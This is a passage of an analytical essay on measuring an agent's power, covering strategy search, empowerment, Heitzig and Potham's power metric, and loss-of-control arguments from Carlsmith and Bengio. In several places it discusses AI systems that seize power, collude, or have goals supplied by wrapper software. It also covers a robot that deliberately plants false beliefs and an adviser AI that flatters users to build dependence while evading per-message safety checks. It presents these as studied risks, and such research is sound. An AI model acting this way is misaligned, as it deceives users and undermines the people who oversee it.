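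Miles also wanted to separate power now from the potential for power later, which this answer doesn't do. Setting a time horizon helps. A system that needs a week to get out can do nothing outside within the next hour, even if it already has the whole plan. Time spent searching must also count towards the horizon. A system that needs six days to find a plan and one day to carry it out will get out at the same time as one that already knows a seven-day plan, but a hint could let the first system get out tomorrow.

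### Simple strategies and fast ones

Logicians have approached Pace's question by restricting which strategies count. Work on *natural strategic ability* considers only simple strategies, because people are bad at executing complex plans and unlikely to come up with them. *Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (2020) defines such a strategy as a list of rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in the conditions. An agent can achieve a goal at level k if some strategy with a complexity of at most k achieves it.

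*Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) adds probabilities, so one can ask whether a strategy of complexity at most k achieves the goal with a probability of at least, say, 0.8. In the two-door example, "always open the left door" has complexity 1, if "always" counts as one symbol, and gets the gold half the time. "If the sign points left, open the left door; otherwise open the right door" has complexity 2 and gets the gold 80% of the time. The agent can therefore get the gold with probability 0.8 when k is 2 but not when k is 1.

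A simple strategy can still be very hard to find. "Always enter 471903" is a single rule with a complexity of 1, just like "always open the left door". A limit on complexity is a reasonable guide to which strategies an agent could remember and follow once they were explained, but a much poorer guide to which ones it could discover.

Dima and Jamroga (2023), in *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, object that any particular limit is arbitrary. If a coffee machine is usable with a recipe of 10 symbols, why not with 11? They limit instead how fast the computing time may grow as the problem gets bigger. Their definition applies to a family of games with the same players and the same possible actions. A *general strategy* is a program that receives a full description of one of the games and the player's observations so far, and always returns an action. Let C be a class of permitted growth rates,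 such as all polynomials. A player has *uniform C-ability* to achieve a goal if there is a general strategy such that

1. in every game of the family, following the strategy achieves the goal whatever the other players do; and
2. for some function f in C, the program never takes more than f(n, i) steps to choose an action, where n is the length of the game's description and i is the length of the observations.

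For a group of players, there is one such program for each member.

Their running example is a coffee machine. Alice and then Bob make a series of choices between requesting sugar and skipping. The machine sweetens Bob's cup only if the m-th Fibonacci number is odd, where m is the total number of requests. (Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the previous two: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on.) Two consecutive Fibonacci numbers are never both even, so Bob can always get sugar by choosing correctly on his last turn.

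How long Bob needs depends on his program. The most obvious program calculates the hundredth Fibonacci number by adding the two before it, calculating each of those the same way, and so on, which takes about 10²¹ steps. A program that stores its earlier results needs about 100 additions. Bob could also skip the calculation, since a Fibonacci number is even exactly when its position is a multiple of 3. He presses the same buttons with all three methods, so they follow the same policy. By the definition, Bob has the ability even if he knows only the first method, which is too slow to be useful. Dima and Jamroga note that they don't require the agent to be able to verify that the strategy wins.

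Dima and Jamroga also describe a game in which the difficulty is more fundamental. A player sees a logical formula, such as "(x or not y) and (not x or z)", and an opponent secretly picks one of the bracketed clauses. The player then declares each variable true or false, and wins if this makes the chosen clause true. Because the player doesn't know which clause was chosen, only an assignment that makes every clause true guarantees a win. In this example, making x and z true is enough. Trying every assignment will find one that works if it exists, but each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Dima and Jamroga prove that no polynomial-time program wins every winnable game of this kind unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt.

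The result changes if the player may use a different program for each formula, which Dima and Jamroga call *adaptive* ability. For every winnable formula there is a short, fast program with the right answer already written into it. They introduced adaptive ability with security in mind, because an attacker can prepare a new attack each time the defender changes the key. But it doesn't count the time spent preparing, which is when the search takes place.

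Neither notion is much help in describing a chess player. Chess on an ordinary board is one game of a fixed size, so there is no growth to limit. Dima and Jamroga show that if one agent has a winning strategy in a single game, it also has one whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of observations. In chess, a program that carries out such a strategy might contain an enormous table of positions. To describe what a human player can find in three minutes, we have to go back to particular limits, which are arbitrary.

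Working out what an agent could find may require a search as hard as the agent's own. For simple strategies, *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search for a suitable strategy as the main practical bottleneck in checking whether an agent has an ability. Dima and Jamroga prove that no procedure can correctly determine in every case whether an agent has uniform ability. Pace's question can therefore be answered for particular agents and problems, but probably not in general.

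### A fourth condition or part of inference?

The wording of the thesis favours treating search as part of inference. Working out a code from its scrambled form is a kind of inference, so the stranger with too little time and the chess player both fail the inference condition. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, likewise describe planning as a special kind of reasoning that aims to predict the most successful sequence of actions. They point out that the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but perfect play is computationally infeasible and even strong play takes a fairly large neural network.

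Treating search as part of inference also avoids a distinction that is hard to draw in trained systems. Some chess programs examine a tree of possible moves before choosing one. Others use a neural network that proposes a move immediately, and training may have built the results of many earlier searches into that network. It isn't obvious whether to attribute the network's move to search or to stored knowledge.

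The two are worth separating mainly because they have different remedies. A stranger without the slip needs information, and a faster computer won't help. A stranger with the slip already has enough information but needs more time or a faster computer. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction in their account, using "computational uncertainty" for uncertainty that more computation would reduce. People who rely on an AI system not having some piece of information should worry about leaks. If they rely on it not working something out, they should worry whenever it gets more computing power.

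Treating search as a separate component also makes value judgement easier to describe. When an agent fails to recognise that an option fits a goal, the fault is in either its world model or its search, so recognition doesn't need a component of its own.

The thesis therefore doesn't need a fourth condition, as long as "can infer" means what the agent can infer with its actual reasoning in the time available. A measure of power should still report search separately from world-model accuracy. Otherwise the stranger with the slip and the stranger without it could get the same score, even though a faster computer would help only one of them.

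Search isn't completely independent of goals, because what agents want affects what they think about. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two cases in which an AI system might never consider a plan to seize power. In the first, the system would have rejected the plan anyway, just as many employees never think of embezzling from their company and would dismiss the idea if they did. In the second, the system would have chosen the plan if it had thought of it, as when a sociopath who feels no guilt fails to think of robbing an elderly neighbour. Carlsmith is more worried about relying on the second case, because safety would then depend on a superintelligent system continuing to make mistakes.

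Giving the agent a suitable goal helps tell these cases apart. If a security auditor asked the employees how someone could steal from the company, they might think of several ways. The sociopath already has a goal that robbery would serve but still misses the opportunity.

### Four other divisions

A *could/would/should algorithm* has a list of actions it could take and an estimate of the payoff of each. It goes through the estimates and takes the action with the highest one. This is search only in a narrow sense, because the algorithm already has the list and the estimates. Such an algorithm can be built around any made-up actions and payoffs. For the stranger with the slip, comparing a million payoffs would be easy, and nearly all of the work would be calculating which code has the high payoff.

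Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), names three properties of the AI systems it is concerned with. *Advanced capabilities* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. *Agentic planning* means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that these models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining power over people and the environment. The Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner without strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

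An agent can also be divided into goals, implementation capacity, situational awareness and planning capacity, which can come from different sources. A navigation app plans a route to the driver's chosen destination. The executor of a will supplies everything except the goals, which come from the person who died.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness (its tendency to prefer some outcomes to others) and intelligence (which covers both knowledge and reasoning).

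| Division | What the agent can do | What it knows | What it wants | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could/would/should | List of actions | Estimated payoffs | Estimated payoffs | Comparison of the payoffs |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | No separate part | Strategic awareness | Objectives, within agentic planning | Agentic planning |
| Four components | Implementation capacity | Situational awareness | Goals | Planning capacity |
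| Bengio and colleagues | Affordances | Intelligence | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |

Carlsmith's advanced capabilities don't fit into any one column. Being good at hacking, for example, takes access, knowledge and search. His planners don't need any particular opportunities to act, so a system that can only answer questions may count as one.

Carlsmith, like Bengio and colleagues, asks when an AI system is dangerous rather than what it could do. Predicting harm requires knowing the system's actual goals, so it makes sense that their lists include goals. Measuring what the system could achieve instead involves varying the goal. For the same reason, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats agency as distinct from intelligence and measures it partly by how rigid a system's preferences are and how long its goals persist.

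Having all the parts isn't enough if they aren't connected. A language model can write an excellent business plan on request, but in Carlsmith's 2022 report this doesn't count as agentic planning unless the model chooses its output to promote its objectives. The model may also have a sophisticated understanding of the world without using it to plan. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that the system must then behave coherently enough to carry out the plan it chose. The man with the aversion to red sweets could have the right beliefs, a goal and a plan, and still not reach into the bowl.

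### Is it enough to remove one part?

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence to pose the dangers they describe. They conclude that eliminating any one of these would mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk, a point they credit to David Krueger. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probabilities of answers to questions and have no goals of its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also treats one property, autonomy, as necessary for loss of control.

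If a danger requires three things, removing one of them prevents it. But the three don't have to be in the same machine. A program that can work out a safe's code but can't touch the safe can open it with the help of a person who types whatever the program prints, although neither could open it alone. The claim therefore holds for the whole system that does the harm, but for a single component only if nothing around that component supplies the missing part.

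Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could supply the goal. A user could write software that repeatedly asks the Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve something, carries out the answer and includes the results in the next question. The combined system would then have a goal, even though the AI itself still has none. They say that turning the AI into an agent this way, without proper safeguards, could lead to loss of human control.

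Affordances can come from outside too. Bengio and colleagues give locked-in syndrome, a form of nearly complete paralysis, as an example of having no affordances, but many people with the syndrome can move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI system confined to an isolated computer likewise has some affordances, because it can interact with its operators. Intelligence can also come from outside. They warn that narrow AI systems could collude, and a system that can't find a plan may be able to follow one that another system has found.

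A defender of the claim could reply that if a person supplies the goal, any harm is misuse by that person and not loss of control. This is reasonable when the person reads each answer and decides whether to act on it. It is less convincing when the software runs unattended, because a badly specified goal could then lead to actions that the person never wanted and can no longer stop.

Bengio and colleagues propose eliminating goal-directedness and also greatly limiting affordances, because agency comes in degrees and safety needs redundancy. The Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden goal to persist. A second copy would estimate the risk of each answer and block it if the probability of harm were too high. Such checks might stop an ordinary user from building an agent, but not someone who had their own copy of the system and could switch them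 off. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are insufficient here and also call for laws and international treaties.

Removing part of an agent is less secure if someone can easily put it back. Giving a system a goal may take one sentence. Telling a stranger the code to a safe may also take one sentence, whether the stranger lacked the evidence or just the time to work it out. Adding affordances may require an internet connection or a cooperative operator. A developer who relies on a system having no goals therefore has to control who can write software around it. If the developer relies instead on the system having few affordances, they have to control who acts on its answers.

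## Existing power measures that allow for belief and limited rationality

POWER and empowerment give the same score to a person who knows which button does what and a person who doesn't. Several recent measures account for what an agent believes or how well it chooses. Wilson and colleagues come closest to separating physical capability, world-model accuracy and value judgement. They define several kinds of empowerment, which differ in which actions they allow and whether they are calculated from the actions' true effects or their believed effects.

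### Objective, subjective and actual empowerment

Empowerment is calculated from the probability of each observation after each action. Using the true probabilities gives *objective empowerment*, the control an agent could have in principle, while using the agent's own beliefs gives *subjective empowerment*, the control it thinks it has. Both are kinds of potential empowerment, because the calculation allows the agent to choose its actions with any probabilities. *Actual empowerment* is calculated using only the ways of acting that the agent's preferences leave open. For example, a footballer with the ball in front of an open goal has high potential empowerment over where it goes next, but lower actual empowerment, because wanting to score leaves only one option.

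Wilson and colleagues calculate potential empowerment in their T-maze, where one arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it enters an arm, it observes the same thing forever. Looking one step ahead gives three different values:

| Situation | What the actions lead to | Empowerment |
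|---|---|---|
| At the start | Left or right: cheese or shock with equal probability. Cue: an arrow | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| In an arm | The same observation whatever the agent does | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| After reading the cue | One arm: cheese. Other arm: shock. Cue: the arrow again | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |

As with the two doors, left and right count as a single action when the agent doesn't know the arrangement. The cue makes them count as two without moving the cheese, so the extra 0.585 bits come from knowledge, not new physical capability.

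The increase also depends on looking only one step ahead. An agent that plans two steps can read the cue and then go to the cheese, so it can be certain of success from the start. If we measure power by what the agent can achieve in two steps, reading the cue uses power it already had.

The simulation doesn't test the difference between objective and subjective empowerment, because the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are fixed to be correct. If they could be wrong, comparing the two values would reveal some false beliefs but miss others. Suppose the agent thinks the arrow always points to the shock. After reading it, the agent still expects three different results from its three actions, so its subjective empowerment is log₂ 3, the same as its objective empowerment. But when it wants cheese, it gets a shock. An agent that thinks the arrow is random would have a subjective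 empowerment of only 1 bit, so the comparison would reveal its error.

Like requiring endorsement, actual empowerment makes an agent's power depend on the goal it happens to have. An agent that always seeks cheese has an actual empowerment of 0 bits at every step, because it always visits the cue and then always enters the arm with the cheese. An agent that chose at random at the start would score higher, even though the cheese-seeker succeeds every time. The cheese-seeker could get the shock just as reliably if it wanted to, but the only way to find that out is to vary its goal.

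Wilson and colleagues would ideally measure "true empowerment", what the agent can actually do, but they say they have no operational definition of it. They want a definition to allow for two departures from the ideal, false beliefs and preferences. Part of the difficulty may be that these affect power differently. A false belief can stop an agent from getting what it wants, while a preference often just determines which of its options it takes.

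Their results also depend on how observations are grouped. In the T-maze that comes with pymdp, a software library for building such agents, an observation consists of a position, a reward and a context, which makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. Because the agent sees its position, every action leads to a different observation, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has read the cue. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences about, in this case the reward. That restores the increase from 1 bit to log₂ 3, but it makes the measure depend on the agent's preferences.

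### Expected and real success

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) imagine a robot that tries to increase people's power without guessing what anyone currently wants. It calculates a person's power from a model of the world and a model of how the person would pursue each possible goal g, which is a set of states the person might want to reach.

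The calculation begins with the value that the person expects from taking action a in state s:

Qᵐ(s, g, a) = E min E[U(s′, g) + γVᵐ(s′, g)].

U is 1 if the next state s′ achieves the goal and 0 otherwise, and Vᵐ is the value the person expects from s′ onward. The first E averages over the person's beliefs about what other people will do, and these beliefs may be wrong. The "min" means the person expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out by a commitment. The second E averages over the possible next states.

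The person then makes a noisy choice. With probability ν they follow a habit. Otherwise they choose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β Qᵐ(s, g, a)).

The person chooses at random if β is 0, and more reliably takes the action they think best as β grows. Averaging Qᵐ over the person's choices gives Vᵐ.

The next step replaces the person's expectations with the robot's best estimate of what will really happen:

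Vᵉ(s, g) = E[U(s′, g) + γVᵉ(s′, g)].

The person still acts on their own expectations, but the average now uses the robot's actual policy and its predictions about other people. Apart from the discount for delay, Vᵉ is the person's real chance of achieving the goal. Their power is

W(s) = log₂ Σ Vᵉ(s, g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Someone who can achieve any of k goals for certain has a power of log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so unreliable chances count for less. With ζ = 2, a 50% chance counts for a quarter as much as a certainty. An appendix gives a version for people who can't see the full state, in which they act on the history of their observations.

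#### Buttons with and without labels

One of Heitzig and Potham's examples shows how knowledge affects a person's measured power. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person who wants one of them can press one of two buttons. Suppose β = 2, ζ = 2, and there are no habits or discounting. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to obeying the person's choice, the person presses the right button with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. The person's power is then log₂(2 × 0.88²), about 0.63 bits.

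Now suppose the buttons work the same way but have no labels. The person has to guess and gets the task they want half the time, so their power is log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because each button still leads to a different task. The labels raise W by 1.63 bits without changing what the person could physically bring about.

If the robot ignores the person and always does task A, W is log₂(1² + 0²), or 0 bits. A person with no influence therefore scores higher than a person with two unlabelled buttons. Even with labels, a person who pressed the wrong button more than about 29% of the time would score below 0. Unreliable control can reasonably count as less power than reliable control, but it is harder to accept that it can count as less power than no control.

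#### Too many options

Limited rationality can also make extra options harmful. Suppose a person has k options, each of which achieves a different goal. They choose the right one with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1),

and W is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is 19 options, which give a power of 2.4 bits. With 100 options, the person chooses correctly only 17% of the time and their power falls to 1.5 bits. Empowerment would rise from 4.2 to 6.6 bits.

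The choice rule is convenient but crude, because β covers every reason a person might choose badly, whether their finger slipped, they ran out of time, or they never thought of the best option. Under the rule, people also choose less reliably when their chances of success are poor. With β = 3, someone choosing between certain success and certain failure chooses correctly 95% of the time. If the better option offers a 10% chance of success and the other offers none, they choose correctly only 57% of the time, even if they know which is better. If success meant survival, they would presumably choose more carefully.

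Different mistakes also need different remedies. In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can ask for confirmation before it acts. Suppose a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time by accident. If the robot asks once for confirmation, both presses are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. If the two presses differ, the person starts again. The robot therefore does the right task 81 times out of 82, or 98.8% of the time. But confirmation wouldn't help someone who had misremembered which button was which, because they would make the same mistake twice.

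### Does more power require truer beliefs?

Better information usually raises the real chance of success, but not always. Heitzig and Potham warn that their robot might deliberately give people false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would make them less successful. For example, villagers might each limit their grazing because they wrongly think the others would punish them for taking too much. This preserves the pasture, so they can all achieve more than if they knew the truth.

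This is a problem for the second condition of the thesis if "correctly infer" means having true beliefs, because the villagers would lose opportunities by learning the truth. A defender could reply that each villager correctly infers that restraint works and is wrong only about why. That reply is fair for some purposes, but it means that an agent's success rate can't measure how accurate its world model is.

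Heitzig and Potham also tested their objective in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a human from most of the places they might want to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told where the human wanted to go. This shows that a robot can learn useful behaviour from the measure in a very simple world, but not that the measure estimates a real person's power well, because the human was simulated too.

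### What the axioms settle

The August 2026 version gives a better justification for adding up goals in this way. Heitzig and Potham start with seven axioms about how a person's chances of achieving different goals should combine into a single measure of power:

- Only the chances matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Power changes smoothly with each chance and rises when any chance rises.
- If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, its chance doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
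- Adding a goal that the person can't achieve makes no difference.
- Moving some chance from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Multiplying every chance by the same factor, as a delay would, doesn't change how situations rank.
- When two situations are completely independent, a person's power in the combined situation is the sum of their powers in each.

The first three axioms imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal. The fourth makes the term for an unattainable goal zero, and the fifth makes the terms grow faster than the chances. The sixth leaves only terms of the form V^ζ, with ζ greater than 1. In the combined situation of the last axiom, the sum for pairs of goals is the product of the two separate sums. A logarithm turns this product into the required addition.

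The fifth axiom is the most questionable. It makes always getting task A count as more power than getting each task half the time. With ζ = 1, which the axiom excludes, both would count as 0 bits. The axiom is sensible for Heitzig and Potham, who want their robot to make people's options reliable, but someone who just wants to describe a person's power has less reason to accept it.

The axioms settle less about how to measure the chance of achieving a single goal, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest of many possible formulas, a discounted probability. They also take the world model, the set of possible goals and the model of human behaviour as given. The behaviour model replaces the 2025 version's equations for expected value and noisy choice. It can still reflect false beliefs, habits and mistakes, but the formula no longer shows which of them is responsible when someone has little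 power. The 2025 version is therefore more useful for separating the causes of failure.

### Measuring an AI agent instead of a person

Both versions measure a human's power as an AI system would estimate it. Applying them to an AI agent would mean putting the agent in the human's place and an outside evaluator in the AI system's place.

An evaluator would have to drop the assumption that the human expects the worst from the robot. Heitzig and Potham say they included it to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. An AI agent might be far too optimistic about what its operators will let it do, so the evaluator would need to find out what the agent expects.

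The evaluator might be able to estimate Vᵉ directly, without a model of noisy choice, by giving the agent each goal in turn, letting it act and counting its successes. This isn't possible for programs that can't be given a new goal. It also doesn't measure what the agent expected to happen, so Vᵐ would need a separate test.

The formula for combining goals may also need to change. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of achieving each of 100 harmful goals. With ζ = 2, its power is log₂(100 × 0.1²), or 0 bits, the same as an agent that is certain to achieve exactly one goal. Discounting unreliable chances makes sense for a robot meant to give people dependable options, but much less sense for assessing a danger, because a 10% chance of disaster is alarming. With ζ = 1, the same agent would have 3.3 bits, but it would be safer to report the individual chances as well.

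Heitzig and Potham's formula for a whole population needs even more caution. It is meant to protect the least powerful people, so it gives the most powerful almost no weight. Anyone looking for an AI agent that had gained too much power would want to give the most powerful the most weight.

### From influence to achievement

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a chain of inequalities that connects Heitzig and Potham's measure to empowerment:

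minimum implied by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment.

*Goal revelation* is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The information from actions is how much the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, influences events. All four quantities are in bits.

The first inequality holds because success gives the goal away. An observer can guess that the person wanted whatever they achieved. If people usually succeed, this guess is usually right, which is impossible unless events carry information about the goal. With N equally likely goals that can't be achieved together, and an average failure rate of x (no more than guessing at random would give), goal revelation is at least

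log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The second inequality holds because a person's goal can affect events only through their actions. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The switchboard discussed earlier has 9 bits of empowerment but zero goal revelation, because people can't affect anything relevant to their goals. The reverse also fails for the interface with swapped connections. Before the swap, the 10% of attempts that fail look the same for both goals, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits, of which the success rate guarantees only 0.53.

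After the swap, an observer who knows about it learns as much as before, because if task A happens, the person must have wanted task B. Goal revelation and the information from actions are both still 0.9 bits, and so is empowerment if the two buttons are the person's only actions. The guaranteed minimum and the success rate both drop to zero.

Information measures miss both this failure and that of the agent that misreads the arrow in the T-maze, because they don't depend on which outcome goes with which goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that no statistic unaffected by relabelling the goals can guarantee any success. The swap leaves the person's goals and physical options intact but makes their world model wrong, so a measure has to compare what they want with what they get to detect the failure.

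Even without such traps, the measures can disagree. In the 1,000 random environments described earlier, average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497 and the average guaranteed minimum was 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 58% of the environments, while goal revelation and the guaranteed minimum were highest in the same state in 42%. The simulated people always chose the action most likely to succeed, so these disagreements come from differences between the measures, not from false beliefs.

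#### Monitoring real users

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a bound that the operator of an AI system could estimate from records of its use. The operator needs to know how often users achieve their goal and how many of the possible goals are achieved on average, intended or not. Suppose there are ten equally likely goals, users achieve their own 80% of the time, and an average of two are achieved each time. A goal picked at random would then be achieved 20% of the time. The difference between 80% and 20% implies at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation, out of a possible 3.3.

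The operator should still look at the success rate itself. If users never achieved their own goal but the average stayed at two, the bound would be 0.32 bits, because consistently missing a goal still gives information about it. The records also have to include what each user wanted, which real users often don't make clear.

Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, the theorems need a rule for how people pursue each goal. If the rule comes from a model, the results apply to real people only as far as the model is accurate. The theorems also assume that everyone can see the full state, so they would need further work to cover the two doors and the sign.

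### Power lost through advice

A person can also lose power by getting used to following someone else. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only send messages. In each round, the person follows the advice with probability ε, which represents their reliance on the adviser, and otherwise does what they had planned.

Oberman defines the person's power by what they can guarantee, whatever the adviser says. For a goal represented by the utility function u, this is

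W_u(s, ε) = max min V_u,

where the person chooses a policy to maximise the value and the adviser chooses messages to minimise it. The person's policy can't depend on the content of the messages. Their power is the whole list of guaranteed values, one for each u, so there is no need to choose a distribution of goals. One position gives at least as much power as another if it guarantees at least as much for every goal.

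This avoids two features of POWER that Oberman criticises. POWER depends on a distribution of goals, and it counts good luck as power, since a state where rewards are high whatever the agent does has high POWER but gives the agent no control. Oberman objects to empowerment because it doesn't indicate what people can achieve by their own standards.

In the simplest example, a person chooses in each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Alone, they would always do the hard task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, the person does the hard task with probability 1 − ε, so at a reliance of 0.4 they can guarantee only 0.6 per round. More generally, Oberman proves that more reliance never increases what the person can guarantee, as long as the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway.

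#### Have the person's options changed?

The person can still do the hard task, still wants to, and would get the same result from it. If an experimenter controlled their movements directly, they would complete the hard task every time. Under the earlier test of physical possibility, their options are unchanged, but their power has fallen.

Oberman's model can also be read as saying that the person's choice takes effect only with probability 1 − ε because the link between choice and action sometimes fails. If the agent is only the part that chooses, then the person has lost some physical control. Either way, they haven't acquired a false belief or a new goal. The nearest earlier case is the man who judges that a red sweet would be nice but can't reach for it.

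Changing the incentives would help show what kind of limitation this is. A driver who follows every instruction from a navigation app would presumably stop at a collapsed bridge. If so, some of the driver's reliance is willingness to go along with the app when little is at stake, rather than inability to do otherwise. In the model, ε is the same whatever the stakes, so the model may exaggerate the loss of power in emergencies.

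The result also depends on considering the worst possible adviser. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, a person with a reliance of 0.9 does it every time, but can guarantee doing it only 10% of the time. Oberman accepts this because the person couldn't resist if the adviser stopped being helpful. Heitzig and Potham's measure would use the actual success rate of 100%. That rate better predicts how the person will do with this adviser, but the guaranteed rate is more useful for judging how badly things could go if the adviser changed.

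#### How reliance grows

Reliance changes from round to round according to the equation

new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where δ is how quickly it fades and η is how strongly the latest message encourages it. Oberman supposes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it more also approve of it more. A flattering message that builds dependence then costs some approval now but earns more later.

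In one numerical example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 when it is sent and can raise it by 0.01 in every later round. Each round counts 95% as much as the one before. In a 15-round session, a message in the first round brings a later gain of about 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, so the adviser's best policy is to build dependence. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser should start with 64 such messages, which raise the person's reliance from 0 to 47%.

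A safety check on individual messages wouldn't prevent this, because no message can change the person's behaviour in that round by more than the current ε. Every message therefore passes while ε keeps growing. An external cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Resetting reliance to zero after short enough sessions removes the adviser's incentive to build it, but neither measure undoes harm that has already happened.

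Oberman leaves out several other effects of advice. People in the model either follow a message or ignore it, so they can't use it to improve their own plans, as a driver might after guessing from a detour that there was traffic ahead. They also don't lose their knowledge of how to manage alone, and their goals don't change. Power falls in this model only because people get into the habit of deferring.

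### Believed and effective power

Heitzig and Potham's two values make it possible to separate *believed power*, which depends on the chances an agent expects, from *effective power*, which depends on its real chances. Heitzig and Potham use only the real chances to calculate W, but the same formula would work with either. The two can differ in both directions:

| Situation | Chance the person expects | Real chance | Empowerment |
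|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled buttons | 88% | 88% | 1 bit |
| Two unlabelled buttons, person expects the worst | 0% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Connections swapped without the person noticing | 90% | 0% | 0.9 bits |

Which resources an agent pursues depends on how much power it believes they would give it. Suppose an AI agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, and has time to get either an administrator's password or a faster computer. It expects the password to raise its chance to 90% and the computer to raise it to 30%. But the password has expired and wouldn't help, while the computer would actually raise its chance to 80%. The agent pursues the password, which an observer might reasonably call power-seeking, but its effective power stays the same.

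Theorems about which states give an agent the most options therefore don't directly predict what a real agent will seek unless its beliefs about those options are roughly right. An overseer who wants to predict whether the agent will go after the password needs to know how much the agent expects the password to help with its present goal. Whether it is safe to give the agent the faster computer depends instead on what the agent could really do with it.

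Underestimates also tend to last longer than overestimates. An agent that overestimates the password will probably try it and find that it doesn't work, but one that underestimates the computer may never use it and so never learn what the computer can do. The agent's effective power can then stay low for a long time and rise suddenly when someone tells it what the computer is for.

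## A measure in stages, with a worked example

Comparing believed power with effective power shows whether an agent's expectations are wrong. It doesn't show what limits the agent, since an agent with accurate expectations can still have little power. One way to find out is to compare the agent with improved versions of itself, such as one with the same evidence but a correct world model. A measure built on this idea can use pieces that already exist. For each goal, it reports four success rates:

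- *Full-information value* is the success rate of the best plan for an agent that knows the true state.
- *Observation-limited value* is the success rate of the best policy that depends only on what the agent observes.
- *Model-limited value* is the success rate, in the real world, of the policy that is best according to the agent's own world model.
- *Actual value* is the success rate of the policy the agent really follows when given the goal.

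Each step down the list adds back one of the agent's limitations. The drop from full-information to observation-limited value is the *information cost*, the drop from observation-limited to model-limited value is the *model cost*, and the drop from model-limited to actual value is the *evaluation cost*.

Existing measures of power use the two ends of the list. POWER is based on an average of full-information values, and the measure Turner proposed in 2020 is an average of actual values. The middle comes from research on decision-making. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare people who read a chart with an ideal reader who uses the same chart perfectly. This lets them tell whether people failed to extract the information or extracted it but chose badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning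 in Large Language Models*, similarly ask a language model for a probability and, separately, for a decision, then work out which decision would have been best if the stated probability were right. The loss from making that decision corresponds to the model cost, and the remaining loss to the evaluation cost.

### The two doors in four stages

In the two-door example, the sign points to the gold 80% of the time. Suppose an agent thinks the sign points at random. When given the goal of getting gold, it also misjudges gold as worthless on half of its attempts and walks away.

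An agent that knew where the gold was would get it every time, so the full-information value is 1. The best policy that relies on the sign succeeds 80% of the time, so the observation-limited value is 0.8. An agent that thinks the sign is random has no reason to prefer either door. If it tosses a coin, it gets the gold half the time, which makes the model-limited value 0.5. This agent tries for the gold only half the time, so its actual value is 0.25. It therefore loses 0.2 to limited information, 0.3 to its inaccurate model and 0.25 to its evaluation.

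The coin toss affects how often this agent succeeds. According to its world model, following the sign, ignoring it and doing the opposite would each succeed half the time, so all three policies tie for best. In reality they succeed 80%, 50% and 20% of the time, so the measure has to specify how the agent chooses between tied policies.

The agent might also have the goal of getting coal or of walking away, and it misjudges neither:

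| Goal | Full-information | Observation-limited | Model-limited | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Coal | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walking away | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| W, in bits | 1.585 | 1.189 | 0.585 | 0.392 |

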